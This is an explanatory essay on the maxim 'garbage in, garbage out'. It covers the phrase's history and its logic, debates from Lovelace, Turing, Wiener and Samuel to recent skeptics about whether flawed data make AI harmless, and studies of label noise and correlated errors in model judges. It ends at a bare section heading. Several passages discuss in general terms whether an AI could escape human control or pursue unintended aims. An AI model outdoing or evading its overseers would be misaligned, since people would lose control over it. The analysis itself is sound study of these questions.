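# Garbage in, garbage out: judging claims about machine learning and AI risk by the quality of the inputs

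## Where "garbage in, garbage out" came from and what it means

"Garbage in, garbage out", often shortened to GIGO, is a computing maxim from the 1950s. It means that a computer given bad data or a bad program returns bad answers. Programmers first used it about machines that followed written instructions step by step. People now apply it to artificial intelligence (AI), especially machine learning, in which a system derives its own rules from examples. Many of them mean it as a warning. A March 2026 blog post, Language Log's *Garbage in garbage out*, applied it to the spread of fake scientific papers and added that AI had magnified the danger. Others find the maxim reassuring. They reason that if an AI system can only return what flawed people put in, it will never be capable enough to be dangerous. Whether the maxim supports that conclusion depends on what it means, and its early users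 did not all mean the same thing.

### The history of the phrase

The idea behind "garbage in, garbage out" is older than the phrase. In 1864, Charles Babbage, the English mathematician who designed mechanical calculating engines, recalled that two members of Parliament, one from each House, had asked him whether the right answers would come out if he put wrong figures into the machine. He wrote that he could not understand the "confusion of ideas that could provoke such a question".

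People usually stop quoting there, but Babbage went on to offer something like an answer, a machine that some wrong figures would not spoil. He said he could build his Analytical Engine, the more general of his designs, so that if an operator stopped it at any turn of the handle and moved its number wheels to other digits, it would still do the next calculation correctly. He thought this useless, since the owner ought to keep the mechanism locked under glass.

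The phrase's earliest known appearance in print is in The Hammond Times, an Indiana newspaper, on 10 November 1957. Word Histories' *‘garbage in, garbage out’* reproduces the article, which introduced readers to the slang of the mathematicians who ran the US Army's computers. One of them, Specialist William D. Mellin, explained that if someone had programmed a problem sloppily, "the answer will be just as incorrect". The machine could not correct the programmer's mistakes because it "can't think for itself".

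The reporter introduced the phrase when describing debugging, the stage when a programmer checks the results and decides whether to correct the problem and run it again. The article mentions the need for the right figures, so bad data was also a concern, but the mistakes Mellin described were in the program. Mellin justified the maxim with a claim about what the computers of 1957 could not do.

Within four years of the Hammond article, "garbage" could mean a sloppy program, a poor operator or bad data. Shapiro (2006), in *Antedatings in the Yale Book of Quotations*, found the phrase in a business journal of winter 1959, which credited it to an unnamed consultant. Zimmer (2005), in *GIGO (1961)*, found Vice-Admiral John T. Hayward using it in July 1961 to argue that "the system is only as good as the men who operate it." In October of that year a Virginia newspaper explained it as a matter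 of "the quality of information fed into" the machine, which is how most people understand it now.

By 1964 people were using the phrase outside computing. Uses from that year collected by Word Histories include an essay that treated the market as a computer and rigged prices as its garbage, and a letter from a bank executive who applied "GIGO" to the Pittsburgh Post-Gazette. A Cincinnati science writer reported a longer version, GIGOAMS, which added "At Machine Speed".

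Several books credit the phrase to George Fuechsel, an IBM instructor. Atlas Obscura's *Is This the First Time Anyone Printed, ‘Garbage In, Garbage Out’?* traces the attribution to a comment Fuechsel left on a blog in 2004. He wrote that he had come up with the phrase in 1958 or 1959, while teaching customers in New York about the IBM 305 RAMAC computer, and had believed ever since that it was his, but he ended by asking "Did I?" In 2007 an anonymous editor added the claim to Wikipedia as fact, and another editor asked for a citation. A book with the same story came out about three years later, and in 2011 it became Wikipedia's citation. The Hammond article appeared before the dates Fuechsel gave, so he was not the first to use the phrase, though he may well have come up with it independently. Mellin did not claim to have invented it.

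Some people disliked the maxim from early on. In December 1961 the Los Angeles Times printed a letter from W. E. Patton, who complained that data processing people had coined "Gigo" in order "to defend their position". He thought they seldom looked beyond the machine room. A proper system, he wrote, should cover input, processing and output, and have controls that secure the right result. The entry *GIGO* in the Jargon File, a glossary of hacker vocabulary, supports his claim that the phrase was used defensively. It describes the phrase as a standard reply to users who complain that a program mishandled imperfect input. In 1971 the computer magazine C&A argued instead that because of "garbage in, garbage out" computer professionals had a duty to apply common sense, starting with the data they accepted.

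Patton's complaint also exposes a gap in Mellin's reasoning. A program that rejects a birth date in the year 2190 catches one kind of garbage without thinking. To stop a mistake, a machine needs a check, which someone can build.

Later in the 1960s the phrase acquired a second ending. US Representative Cornelius Gallagher gave a speech on computers and the loss of privacy, printed in the Congressional Record as *Technology and Society* (Gallagher, 1969). According to *Promising Future, Complex Past*, an online exhibition by the National Library of Medicine, he closed by hoping to rid non-professionals of the notion that GIGO really means "Garbage in, gospel out". Writers have continued to present the joke as new. The Jargon File calls it "more recent", and the trade magazine Baseline (2005) introduced it as the new GIGO principle.

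This version is aimed at the people who read the output. A Washington Post column from July of the same year, *The 'Mysterious' Computer Will Not Abet Witch-Hunts* (1969), observed that people who believe too readily in print often give "an even higher credibility" to computer printouts. A recent case illustrates both versions. Researchers invented a disease called bixonimania and described it in bogus papers. According to Smithsonian Magazine's *Scientists Invented a Disease to Test Whether AI Knew It Was Fake*, in April 2024 Google's Gemini explained what caused the condition, and ChatGPT told users whether their symptoms might fit it. The input was garbage, and the output had the tone of a medical reference book. Such misplaced trust can do harm even when the system is weak.

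The original phrase was also reassuring. World Wide Words' *Garbage in, garbage out* suggests that it caught on with a public worried about automation because it portrayed computers as "just dumb beasts" that needed intelligent handlers. A poem in the Australian Women's Weekly of April 1969, which Lifehacker Australia reprinted, describes computers that can only reflect "the natures of their tutors". But experts disagreed about this as early as 1960, when the mathematician Norbert Wiener and the computer scientist Arthur Samuel disputed whether a machine could go beyond what its makers put into it.

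### The logic of the maxim

The maxim means that if the input is bad, the output is bad. Two further conclusions that people often draw from it do not follow. An electricity bill shows why. The company calculates it by multiplying the units on the customer's meter by the price per unit.

"Garbage in, garbage out" does not imply that good input gives good output. Inferring that it does is a mistake logicians call denying the antecedent. If the company's staff read every meter correctly but the program still uses last year's price, every bill will be wrong.

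Bad output does not prove bad input, because other things can also spoil an answer. For example, a customer who owes $93.00 gets a bill for $9,300, and the company assumes the meter was misread and sends someone to read it again. The reading and the calculation were both right, but the printer had dropped the decimal point. Inferring bad input from bad output is a fallacy called affirming the consequent.

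A defender of the maxim might fairly reply that last year's price was itself garbage, since Mellin counted the program as part of the input. But if "input" covers the data, the program and the working order of the machine, good input guarantees good output by definition, because a "good program" is one that turns right figures into right answers. The maxim's converse is then true, but it doesn't help anyone predict which systems will fail. It is easy to switch between the two senses of "input", using the wide one to make the maxim sound certain and the narrow one to blame the data.

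Even the maxim itself is not strictly true. Say the customer used 310 units at 30 cents each, which comes to $93.00. A careless clerk enters 300 units at 31 cents. Both entries are wrong, and the bill still comes to exactly $93.00. The same thing happens in ordinary arguments:

- All fish are mammals.
- Whales are fish.
- Therefore whales are mammals.

Both premises are false, the reasoning is valid, and the conclusion is true. Validity guarantees only that true premises lead to a true conclusion. If the premises are false, the conclusion may be true or false.

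Bad input therefore takes away the reason for trusting the output, which is a weaker claim than the slogan makes. A company that knows its clerk is careless should check the bill, but it cannot conclude that the bill is wrong, let alone that it is as wrong as the entries were, which is what Mellin's "just as incorrect" would imply. Errors can cancel out, carry through unchanged or grow, depending on what they are and what the machine does with them.

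### How a learning system differs from a 1957 program

Mellin worked out every step the machine would take. The builder of a learning system instead supplies examples and a procedure that derives rules from them. The programmer Paul Graham, for example, built one spam filter each way.

*A Plan for Spam* (Graham, 2002) describes about six months of writing spam-filtering rules by hand. One simple rule, searching for the word "click", caught 79.7% of the spam in Graham's collection and wrongly flagged 1.2% of the good mail. But the last few per cent of spam were very hard to catch, and stricter rules threw away more good messages.

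Graham then tried statistics. He took about 4,000 spam messages and about 4,000 good ones. These were the filter's **training data**, the examples from which a learning system adjusts itself. Each message also had a **label**, the answer attached to an example, which here was simply "spam" or "not spam". The program counted how often each word occurred in each pile and turned the counts into a probability that a message containing the word was spam. If a word occurs *b* times in *B* spam messages and *g* times in *G* good ones, the formula is roughly:

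*p* = (*b*/*B*) / (*b*/*B* + 2*g*/*G*)

A word that appears 400 times in 4,000 spam messages and 20 times in 4,000 good ones gets a spam probability of 0.1 / (0.1 + 0.01), or about 0.91. When a new message arrives, the filter picks the fifteen words whose probabilities are furthest from 0.5. It multiplies the fifteen probabilities together, multiplies the fifteen values of 1 − *p* together, where *p* is each word's probability, and divides the first product by the sum of the two products. Two words at 0.97 and 0.99 would alone give 0.9997. The filter treats any message that scores above 0.9 as spam.

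This filter missed fewer than 5 in 1,000 spam messages and lost no good mail. It also gave a high score to "ff0000", the web code for bright red, which was as good a sign of spam as any pornographic term. Graham had not thought of that rule in six months of trying. The filter found it by counting, without any line of the program mentioning it.

Graham, however, chose the 2 in the formula himself. He found by trial and error that doubling the counts from good mail protected real messages, which mattered because most users mind losing a real message about ten times as much as receiving a piece of spam. Many learning systems express this kind of preference as an **objective**, the score that training is designed to improve. Such a system starts with more or less arbitrary numbers. Training runs the system on an example, compares its answer with the label, shifts the numbers slightly in the direction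 that improves the score, and repeats this many times.

The choice of objective can matter a good deal, even when the data stay the same. Hopkins, Reeber and colleagues (1999), in *SPAM E-mail Database*, assembled 4,601 emails at Hewlett-Packard Labs, 1,813 of them spam. Filters built from the collection typically misclassified about 7% of messages. With the same emails and labels, 20 to 25% of the spam got through when the researchers required the filters to lose no good mail.

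The good mail in the Hewlett-Packard collection came from people's own work and personal files, so the name "george" and the telephone area code 650 became signs that a message was genuine. George Forman, one of the collection's four creators, had a number that began with 650. These clues are useful for filtering Forman's own mail but nearly worthless for filtering the mail of a stranger in another state. Hopkins and colleagues warned that anyone building a general filter would have to hide such clues or gather mail from a much wider group.

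A trained system's **generalisation** is how it handles inputs that were not in its training data. This is all that matters for a spam filter, since nobody needs a filter for mail they have already sorted. Graham's filter had a similar weakness. One spam message got past it because it contained "perl", "python" and "morris". Graham wrote about programming languages and had a good friend called Morris. In both cases, the filter can fail even if every training message is real and correctly labelled, because the messages come from only one person or one office.

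Language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, learn in stages. In the first and largest stage, **pretraining**, the model learns to predict the next piece of text across an enormous body of writing. Nobody has to label anything, because the text already contains the right answers. Some of that writing is spam, so the model learns a great deal about spam. A company that wants a spam filter can then use **fine-tuning**, which trains the existing model further on a smaller, chosen set of examples, perhaps a few thousand emails with labels like Graham's.

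The company might then use **reinforcement learning**, in which the system tries actions and the training procedure adjusts it to make actions whose results earn higher rewards more likely. The filter moves messages to the junk folder, gaining a point when the user leaves a message there and losing ten when the user takes one back out. No one supplies the right answer for any particular message.

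This filter could fail even without the sloppy programming that Mellin meant by garbage. The fault could lie in the labels, in the reward, or in whose mail the company collected. Half of Graham's training data was junk mail, and the filter could not have worked without it, but Graham had to avoid labeling any of it as legitimate mail.

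## Stating the argument that flawed inputs make AI harmless

"Garbage in, garbage out" is a warning about results, and by itself it implies nothing about danger. To conclude from it that AI cannot be dangerous, a person has to add further premises, and people who use the slogan this way seldom write them down. In full, the argument runs:

1. The data that people give an AI system are flawed.
2. A system's output cannot be better than its training data. This is the **ceiling claim**.
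3. A system's behaviour reflects only what people put in, so good input is enough for good behaviour. This is the **reflection claim**.
4. Therefore the system is not dangerous. The inference from flawed or merely human-level output to this conclusion is the **harmlessness step**.

Anyone who has read much of the internet will accept premise 1. Premises 2 and 3 are harder to assess, partly because each can mean several things.

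### What would count against the ceiling and reflection claims

The ceiling claim is about ability, and it might mean that a system can do no better than the average example it learned from, the best example, or the best that people could produce. If a chess program learns from the games of club players and then beats all of them, it has done better than its best example. The last and most cautious version of the claim could still hold until the program beats the world champion too. Testing the claim also requires a measure that does not depend on the people who supplied the data. The result of a chess game is one, but essay marks may not be, because a grader can fail to recognise an answer better than their own.

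The reflection claim is about where behaviour comes from. Like the maxim's converse, it is true by definition if "what people put in" covers everything, including the arbitrary numbers training starts from. It becomes testable if it means that a system does only what its developers intended or what its examples contained. Developers might check the data and the objective, find nothing wrong, and still see the system do something that no example contained and nobody asked for. Or they might train two systems on the same data with the same objective, changing only the starting numbers, and find that they behave differently on new inputs, which would show that the data and the objective alone did not determine the behaviour.

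Either claim can be false while the other is true. If a chess program can beat the world champion but does only what its makers wanted, which is to win at chess, the ceiling claim is false and the reflection claim may be true. Conversely, a filter trained on the Hewlett-Packard emails might sort mail worse than any clerk in the office and also throw away a stranger's job offer because the message lacked the name "george" and the area code 650. The ceiling claim is true of that filter, which is no better than its data, but the reflection claim is false because nobody wanted it to behave that way.

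Premise 1 also fits badly with the reflection claim. If a system's behaviour reflects flawed human input, its behaviour should be flawed too. The flaws in human writing include threats and frauds as well as spelling mistakes. Flawed data could make a system safer by making it less capable, but that is the ceiling claim again. Otherwise, the argument has to rely on people noticing the flaws and correcting them in time.

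### Lovelace's remark and Turing's reply

The English mathematician Ada Lovelace gave the best-known early version of the reflection claim in her 1843 notes on Babbage's Analytical Engine. She wrote that the engine "has no pretensions whatever to originate anything" and that it could do "whatever we know how to order it to perform". She meant this as a caution against exaggerated ideas of what the engine could do.

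Lovelace expected a machine that originated nothing to produce better tables than people had, so she did not make the ceiling claim. In the same notes, she compared the values that different astronomers had calculated for about 295 coefficients describing the Moon's motion. Only 101 agreed exactly, and 14 differed even in sign. Some of the disagreement might have come from the observations, but she thought errors in astronomy usually came from the calculations, and that the engine would eliminate those errors entirely.

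In *Computing Machinery and Intelligence* (1950), Alan Turing, one of the founders of computer science, answered what he called Lady Lovelace's objection. One version of it holds that a machine can never surprise anyone. Turing wrote that machines surprised him "with great frequency", largely because he was hasty and careless in working out what they would do. He did not expect this to silence a critic, who would probably credit the surprise to Turing's own mind. But he thought the objection arose because philosophers and mathematicians tend to assume, mistakenly, that anyone who knows a fact immediately knows everything that follows from it. For example, a programmer can know every rule in a program without knowing what the rules will produce.

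Turing returned to Lovelace when he discussed machines that learn. He proposed writing a program to simulate a child's mind and then educating it, partly with signals for reward and punishment, as in reinforcement learning. He had taught one such machine a few things, but admitted that his method was too unorthodox for the experiment to count as a real success. The teacher of a learning machine, he wrote, would often be "very largely ignorant of quite what is going on inside". He therefore found it strange to say that a machine can only do what we know how to order it to do. In a footnote he pointed out that Lovelace's sentence does not contain the word "only".

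Turing also suggested that an idea put into a machine might behave like a hammer striking a piano string, which sounds briefly and then goes quiet. But in a large enough atomic pile, a single neutron from outside can set off a disturbance that grows until it destroys the pile. Turing asked whether a machine could be like the pile, though he did not claim that the comparison proved anything.

Turing's reply answers the claim that programmers must know what their machines will do, but it does not refute the claim that everything a machine does still came from its program and its teaching. Turing responded to the second claim that the same might be true of people. He wrote that nobody can be certain their own original work did not simply grow from a seed planted by a teacher.

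### Wiener and Samuel in 1960

Ten years later Norbert Wiener described something close to the whole argument in order to reject it. In *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation*, published in *Science*, Wiener (1960) wrote that the man in the street assumed machines could not be original. People often said that "nothing can come out of the machine" that has not gone into it. Many concluded that a machine must always remain under human control, and so they "pooh-poohed the dangers".

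Wiener's evidence against them came from programs that played games. The simplest kind gave a fixed weight to each feature of a position, such as the pieces won or their freedom to move, and chose the move with the highest total. A learning program periodically reviewed its earlier games, worked out which weights would best have matched the games it won, and then played on with those. After 10 to 20 hours of this, checkers programs were clearly better than their programmers. They were still clumsy in the endgame, because most of them used the same strategy throughout, and chess programs had reached only the standard of a fair amateur.

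Wiener concluded that machines could already overcome "some of the limitations of their designers", which might make them both effective and dangerous. He allowed that people might eventually understand everything their machines did, but he worried that this understanding would come too late, as when a car hits a wall before the driver can react. He also compared machines with the genies and talismans of folk tales, which grant wishes literally. He wrote that anyone who could not interrupt a machine had better be sure that the purpose they put into it was the one they really wanted.

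Arthur Samuel of IBM had written a checkers program of this kind. *Some Studies in Machine Learning Using the Game of Checkers* (Samuel, 1959) reported that a computer could learn in 8 or 10 hours of machine time to play better than its programmer. Samuel gave the program the rules, a sense of direction and an incomplete list of features that might matter. He did not tell it how much each feature mattered, or whether it helped or hurt.

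Samuel disagreed with Wiener in a reply published in Science on 16 September 1960. Today in Science History's *Arthur L. Samuel Quotes* reproduces part of it. Samuel wrote that a machine "is not a genie" and has no will, and that, apart from the occasional malfunction, "nothing comes out which has not been put in". He argued that any intentions it seems to have are the programmer's, or subsidiary ones that follow from them by the programmer's rules. Anyone who thought otherwise, in his view, had to believe either in magic or that the human will is an illusion and people are as mechanical as machines. Freethink's *AI doomerism isn't new. Meet the original alarmist* shows a 1960 newspaper page on which IBM experts promise that electronic brains are no threat to "Man's World". In *Artificial Intelligence*, Samuel (1962) called the subject "neither a myth nor a threat to man".

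Samuel and Wiener both accepted that a checkers program could outplay its author, so neither could hold the ceiling claim in a form that covered checkers. They disagreed about the reflection claim, and the program gives each of them some support. Its knowledge of checkers went beyond Samuel's, since he did not know the right weights and the program found them by playing. But its aim was still the one he had given it, to win at checkers. Wiener wrote that such machines had escaped the "completely effective control" of their makers. That was true of their moves, which nobody could foresee, but checkers provides no evidence that it was true of their aims.

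Samuel's position is weakest where he mentions subsidiary intentions. A program can follow every rule in deriving such an intention from its programmer's wishes and still produce a result the programmer hates. In Wiener's article, the owner of a bottle factory wants bottles, but the factory makes so many that he goes bankrupt.

*Will the computer outwit man?* (Burck, 1964) set out Samuel's case at greater length in Fortune magazine. By then the program consistently beat him. Samuel put this down to its memory, accuracy and speed, which let it finish in seconds a detailed but unimaginative analysis that would take a person years. He expected machines to rewrite their own rules and even design more powerful machines. But he insisted that no machine could do any of this until someone had shown it how, and that people would stay in control because they would have to understand more and more to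 do so.

He allowed one possible exception, a machine as complex as the brain, which might act independently. Researchers were already building networks whose connections grew stronger after successful responses, such as Frank Rosenblatt's Perceptron, which learned to recognise letters and numbers. Samuel thought a reasonable copy of the brain was about as likely as every American having a heart attack on the same night. Burck estimated that the parts would cost more than a billion billion dollars, at 5 cents a cell and 1 cent a connection. But at those prices, the article's own figures of 10 billion cells with an average of 100 connections each come to about $10 billion.

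This exception matters more now than it did in 1964, because today's language models are artificial neural networks, though not copies of the brain. Their developers specify how training should adjust the connections, but training determines what the finished network does with them. Samuel's confidence depended on someone having shown the machine how to proceed.

In the same Fortune article, Allen Newell and Herbert Simon accepted the conclusion that Samuel had thought absurd. They held that a person is no more or less determinate than a computer. In their view, genes supply the program at birth, and a person's talents and other traits then depend on how they absorb and use the inputs they get from life. If Newell and Simon were right, the reflection claim in its widest sense is as true of people as it is of machines. People can be very dangerous, so the claim would not show that machines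 are harmless.

Wiener's and Samuel's views later became closer than their quarrel suggests. In *Machines Smarter Than Men?*, an interview published in U.S. News & World Report in February 1964, Wiener said that a computer "is just as valuable as the man using it". He said that if people let machines become smarter than themselves, the result would be suicide, not assassination. He also said that the checkers program had beaten Samuel, its inventor, only until Samuel learned a little more about checkers, which seems to conflict with what Samuel told Fortune later that year.

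Commenting on a paper Wiener wrote in the early 1950s, Samuel (1981) approvingly quoted its view that the dangers of the machine were merely those of "our own stupidities and shortcomings". He called Wiener's later fears "almost paranoid". But Wiener had been calm in the early 1950s because he thought machines were far simpler than brains. Samuel admitted that this gap had narrowed, yet he declared the conclusion "still valid". He noted that the fears had largely not come true, which was fair in 1981 but is weak evidence about more capable machines. Both men blamed people for whatever machines might do wrong, but Samuel thought this was a reason not to fear the machines, while Wiener thought people might well go on making the mistakes.

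### Who makes the argument now

Some recent writers who doubt that AI will take over defend part of this argument, and others reach a similar conclusion for different reasons. Michael Borella, writing on the patent-law blog Patent Docs in March 2026, made a version of the ceiling claim. He argued that language models learn from the combined writing of humanity and so produce the "average" of it, which is competent but bland and lacks the insight of a great scientist, engineer or attorney. He added that the supply of text is running out and that models trained on other models' output may amplify existing errors. He also expected models to keep inventing facts, because they generate likely text rather than look up answers in a database.

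Borella concluded partly from this that the AI apocalypse is "almost certainly not coming". He also expected regulation and public resistance, and he doubted the industry's finances and the dexterity of robots. He still counted misinformation, lost jobs and energy use as real problems with AI, and he thought the immediate risk came from "the humans holding the reins".

One of Borella's examples shows that the step from flawed to harmless needs further support. He imagined an AI system managing the construction of a nuclear power plant and getting 2% of its decisions wrong, or 200 in every 10,000, an error rate he called catastrophic. The flaws make this system dangerous, and people are safe only because they refuse to put it in charge.

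The journalist Timothy B. Lee had made a more careful case in late 2023, in Understanding AI's *Why I'm not afraid of superintelligent AI taking over the world*. Lee imagined a physics student who reaches the frontier of the subject after reading 20 textbooks. Reading another 180 would not give her a superhuman understanding of physics, because they would contain little she did not already know. He suspected that AI systems would level off near human performance on many tasks for the same reason.

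Lee argued that chess is different because its rules are simple and fixed, so a program with more computing power can look further ahead. In most of life, new knowledge comes from slow trial and error. Thomas Edison, for example, tested 1,600 materials to find a good filament for the light bulb. This work needs a lot of human help, and much of the knowledge that already exists belongs to companies and armies that would not share it with a rogue AI. Lee accepted that AI might eventually surpass people at almost every cognitive task, but not that a single system would do so quickly enough to take over.

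His version of the ceiling claim would hold even if every textbook were free of errors, because the student would still stop at the frontier of existing knowledge. But it does depend on where new knowledge comes from. A system that could run its own experiments, or check its own answers as a chess program can, might go beyond the textbooks.

In *Why Machines Will Never Rule the World* (second edition, 2025), Landgrebe and Smith reach a similar conclusion by an argument other than "garbage in, garbage out". They hold that an AI equal to human intelligence is impossible for mathematical reasons. According to an announcement of the first edition by the University at Buffalo, Barry Smith's university, they argue that human intelligence is a capability of a complex dynamic system, the brain and central nervous system, and that nobody can model such a system mathematically in a way that lets it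 run inside a computer. Astral Codex Ten's *Your Book Review* quotes the book as explaining that the obstacle exists "not because of any shortcomings in the data", so if Landgrebe and Smith are right, perfect data would not help.

According to the review, Landgrebe and Smith also need the premise that building such an AI requires emulating the kind of system that produces human intelligence. Samuel's checkers program beat him without emulating his brain, though checkers is a tiny task compared with the ones they have in mind. Their subtitle, *Artificial Intelligence without Fear*, suggests that they do infer something like harmlessness, reasoning that people need not fear a machine because it cannot equal human intelligence.

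In September 2026 the computer scientist Cal Newport, in *Superintelligence is a Fairy Tale. But Chasing It Can Still Cause Harm*, denied that Anthropic and OpenAI can create superintelligence, by which he meant AI much too capable for people to control. He did not attribute this limit to training data, and he rejected the harmlessness step outright. He expected "more cyber mayhem than catastrophic risk" if the companies continued as they were, and he blamed reckless OpenAI experiments for hacking attacks that summer. A commenter on the post did make the reflection claim, writing that an AI "only has as much agency as the human inputs" and the guardrails around it, but also thought it irresponsible to let such systems run open-ended tasks.

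The argument is strongest if a defender combines Lee's ceiling claim with Samuel's reflection claim and drops premise 1. To take over of its own accord, an AI system would have to outdo the people who tried to stop it and want something they did not want. It would have no decisive advantage if its abilities leveled off near theirs, and no reason to use an advantage if it shared their aims. On this reasoning either claim is enough by itself, so a critic has to refute both. Samuel relied on the reflection claim, so he saw no threat even though he had seen a program outplay its author.

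Even this version of the argument applies only to a machine acting for itself. If a system's behaviour reflects what people put into it, someone who gives it a harmful aim should expect harmful behaviour.

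## Checking which errors in training data do damage

The argument's first premise, that the data are flawed, is easy to accept, but how much damage the errors do depends on how they relate to one another as well as on how many there are. Suppose a company pays people to label emails as spam or genuine, and one label in ten is wrong. A tired worker who sometimes presses the wrong key makes **random errors**, which differ from one example or person to the next and so cancel out across a large number. **Shared errors** go in the same direction for most people or examples, so combining them does not remove them. This would happen if the company's instructions wrongly told everyone to mark invoices as spam. **Planted errors** are put in on purpose, as a spammer might do after getting a job as a labeller. Spam filters trained on these three sets of labels would behave very differently, even if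 the error rate were 10% in each.

### Random errors

Suppose 101 people each judge whether an email is spam, each is right 60% of the time, and the majority answer becomes the label. If their errors are independent, the number who are right averages 60.6, with a standard deviation of √(101 × 0.6 × 0.4), or about 4.9. The majority is wrong only when 50 or fewer are right, which is about two standard deviations below the average and happens about 2% of the time. The label is therefore right about 98% of the time, compared with 65% for three labellers and 75% for eleven.

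This result is called the Condorcet jury theorem, after the eighteenth-century French mathematician who proved it. It requires each person to be right more often than wrong. If each were right only 40% of the time, the majority of 101 would be right about 2% of the time. It also requires people to make their mistakes independently. If all 101 learned from the same bad manual and made exactly the same mistakes, the majority would be right 60% of the time, the same as one person alone.

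A learning system can average out mistakes even when each example has only one label, because it combines evidence from many similar examples. Angluin and Laird (1988), in *Learning From Noisy Examples*, worked out how much evidence it needs. They imagined a customs official learning to recognise smugglers from travellers whose luggage has already been searched. Each search has the same probability η of giving the wrong verdict, whoever the traveller is. Now take a rule for spotting smugglers that is wrong about a fraction *d* of travellers. The rule disagrees with the recorded verdict when one of the two is wrong and the other is right, which happens with probability:

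*d*(1 − η) + (1 − *d*)η = η + *d*(1 − 2η)

A perfect rule has *d* = 0, so it disagrees with a fraction η of the verdicts. As long as η is below one half, every worse rule disagrees more often. The official can therefore choose the rule that disagrees least, and with enough travellers it will probably be close to the right one. This number is enough:

*m* = 2 ln(2*N*/δ) / (ε²(1 − 2η)²)

Here *N* is the number of rules the official is considering, ε is the error rate the official will accept, and δ is the acceptable chance of ending up with a worse rule than that. In Angluin and Laird's example, ε is 0.2 and δ is 0.02. With 1,000 candidate rules, about 900 travellers are enough if 10% of the verdicts are wrong. If 40% are wrong, the number rises to about 14,400, and at 45% it is about 57,600. At 50% the verdicts are no better than coin tosses, and no number is enough. Laird later showed that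 fewer examples would do, but random errors still increase the number needed, and they make learning impossible only when they remove all the information from the verdicts.

In practice, neural networks tolerate random errors well. In *Deep Learning is Robust to Massive Label Noise*, Rolnick, Veit and colleagues (2017) trained networks on images they had deliberately mislabelled. In their most extreme test, on pictures of handwritten digits, they added 100 random labels for every correct one. Because a random label is right one time in ten, about 11 of every 101 labels for a picture of a 7 were "7", and about 10 were each of the other digits. The best network still read more than 90% of new digits correctly. On ImageNet, a harder collection of photographs, a network trained with five random labels per correct one put the right category among its five best guesses 70% of the time.

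The networks needed a lot of correct examples to do this. With 10 random labels for each correct one, they needed about 2,000 correct labels to reach 90% accuracy on the digits, and with 50 they needed about 10,000. Rolnick and colleagues also made one wrong digit more common than the others, using 20 added labels for each correct one. The network did about as well as before until the favoured wrong digit was nearly as common as the right one. This fits the jury theorem's condition, adapted to ten options, that the right answer must be the most common one even if it falls short of a majority.

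Later work supports the finding about scale. *Robustness of Probabilistic Models to Low-Quality Data* (2025) reports training a newer kind of network from scratch on 1.28 million ImageNet photographs. Accuracy rose slightly when half the labels were wrong, probably because that version of the experiment used more computing. On two much smaller image collections, accuracy fell as the errors increased.

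Karr and Ruane (2026), in *Effects of Training Data Quality on Classifier Performance*, kept adding errors until learning failed. They trained four kinds of classifier to tell which of three viruses a fragment of DNA came from, then retrained them on copies of the data with more and more letters randomly changed. Accuracy fell in a straight line until each letter had about a 75% chance of being changed, and then it collapsed. The collapse surprised them, but it probably happened because DNA has four letters. If a letter has a 75% chance of turning into one of the other three at random, all four are equally likely, and the result carries no information about the original letter. With two labels, the same thing happens at a 50% error rate.

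Past that point, all four classifiers assigned almost every fragment to the same virus. Their agreement with one another, which had fallen as the data got worse, rose again because they were all wrong in the same way.

### Shared errors

Angluin and Laird's guarantee depends on every example having the same chance of a wrong label. They gave an example of what can happen otherwise, which can be adapted to email. Suppose every message in a collection is spam, and one tenth of the messages are fake invoices. Labellers wrongly mark 60% of the fake invoices and 48% of the other messages as genuine. Overall, 49.2% of the labels are wrong, still less than half. But the true rule, that everything is spam, disagrees with 49.2% of the labels, while the false rule that only fake invoices are genuine disagrees with 47.2%. A learner that picks the rule with the fewest disagreements will pick the false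 one, and more data will make that outcome more certain.

Human labellers often err this way because some cases confuse nearly everyone. Developers now also use language models as labellers, to grade answers, filter training text and supply the rewards for reinforcement learning. They sometimes combine several models, hoping each will catch the others' mistakes. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) tested this with nine models from seven companies. Each model judged 1,000 pairs of sentences, deciding whether the second followed from the first, contradicted it or did neither. The answer that most of 100 human annotators had chosen counted as correct.

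Kohli measured how far the judges' errors overlapped with φ, the average correlation between the errors of two judges. It is 0 if they err independently and 1 if they always err together. A standard formula from survey statistics converts this into the number of independent votes that *k* judges are worth:

*n* = *k* / (1 + (*k* − 1)φ)

The average correlation was 0.391, so the nine judges were equivalent to 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.391), or about 2.2 independent votes. Independent judges with the same individual accuracy would have been right about 94% of the time by majority vote. The actual panel was right 72.0% of the time, and its best member alone was right 71.8% of the time. Even when all nine agreed, they were wrong about 9% of the time. Adding more judges like these would hardly help, since the formula can never give more than about 2.6 votes at this correlation. By the same formula, 101 human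 labellers whose errors had a correlation of only 0.1 would be equivalent to about nine independent ones.

People disagreed about many of the sentence pairs in this test, so some of the "errors" may be reasonable readings. But models also share errors on questions with clear answers. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models on more than 14,000 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had been guessing. Models from the same company agreed more often when wrong, and so did more accurate models, even from different companies. These results suggest that as models improve, their remaining mistakes will be harder to catch by asking another model.

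*Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports an even higher overlap. Models that got a question wrong picked the same wrong option 87% of the time. At least one of the 15 models was right on 98.4% of the questions, but a majority vote of all 15 scored 84.3%, below the best single model's 90.5%.

Shared errors also explain a dispute about reinforcement learning. In a common method of training models to reason, the model attempts a maths problem many times and earns a reward whenever its answer matches the one on file. Some researchers had reported that the method worked nearly as well when every answer on file was wrong. Zhu and Kang (2026), in *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, checked 20 of these supposedly wrong answers and found that 8 were right. Some problems had several valid answers, and in other cases the checking software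 had failed to recognise the correct answer written in a different form.

Zhu and Kang removed about 16% of the data to leave only answers that really were wrong, and retrained the model. It scored 8 to 10% lower than a model trained on correct answers, and no better than a model rewarded only for putting its answer in a box. The wrong answers had come from the same model, so the training rewarded it for mistakes it already tended to make. Replacing the answers with random numbers was worse still, and left the model less accurate than before training.

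Lower error rates did less harm, with accuracy falling by only 1.5% when a tenth of the answers were wrong. *Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning in Large Language Models with One Training Example* (2025) had similarly found that training still worked well when 60% of the answers were wrong at random. At 90%, though, training on about 120 correct answers mixed with more than a thousand wrong ones helped the model less than training on a single correct example.

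Zhu and Kang also tested the effect of accidental human errors. They took 600 examples from a well-known dataset for turning ordinary questions into database queries, and found errors in 372 of them. Models trained on the original examples were 5 to 12% less accurate than models trained on the corrected ones. "Garbage in, garbage out" holds in this case, and the remedy is to fix the data.

### Junk text and recycled output

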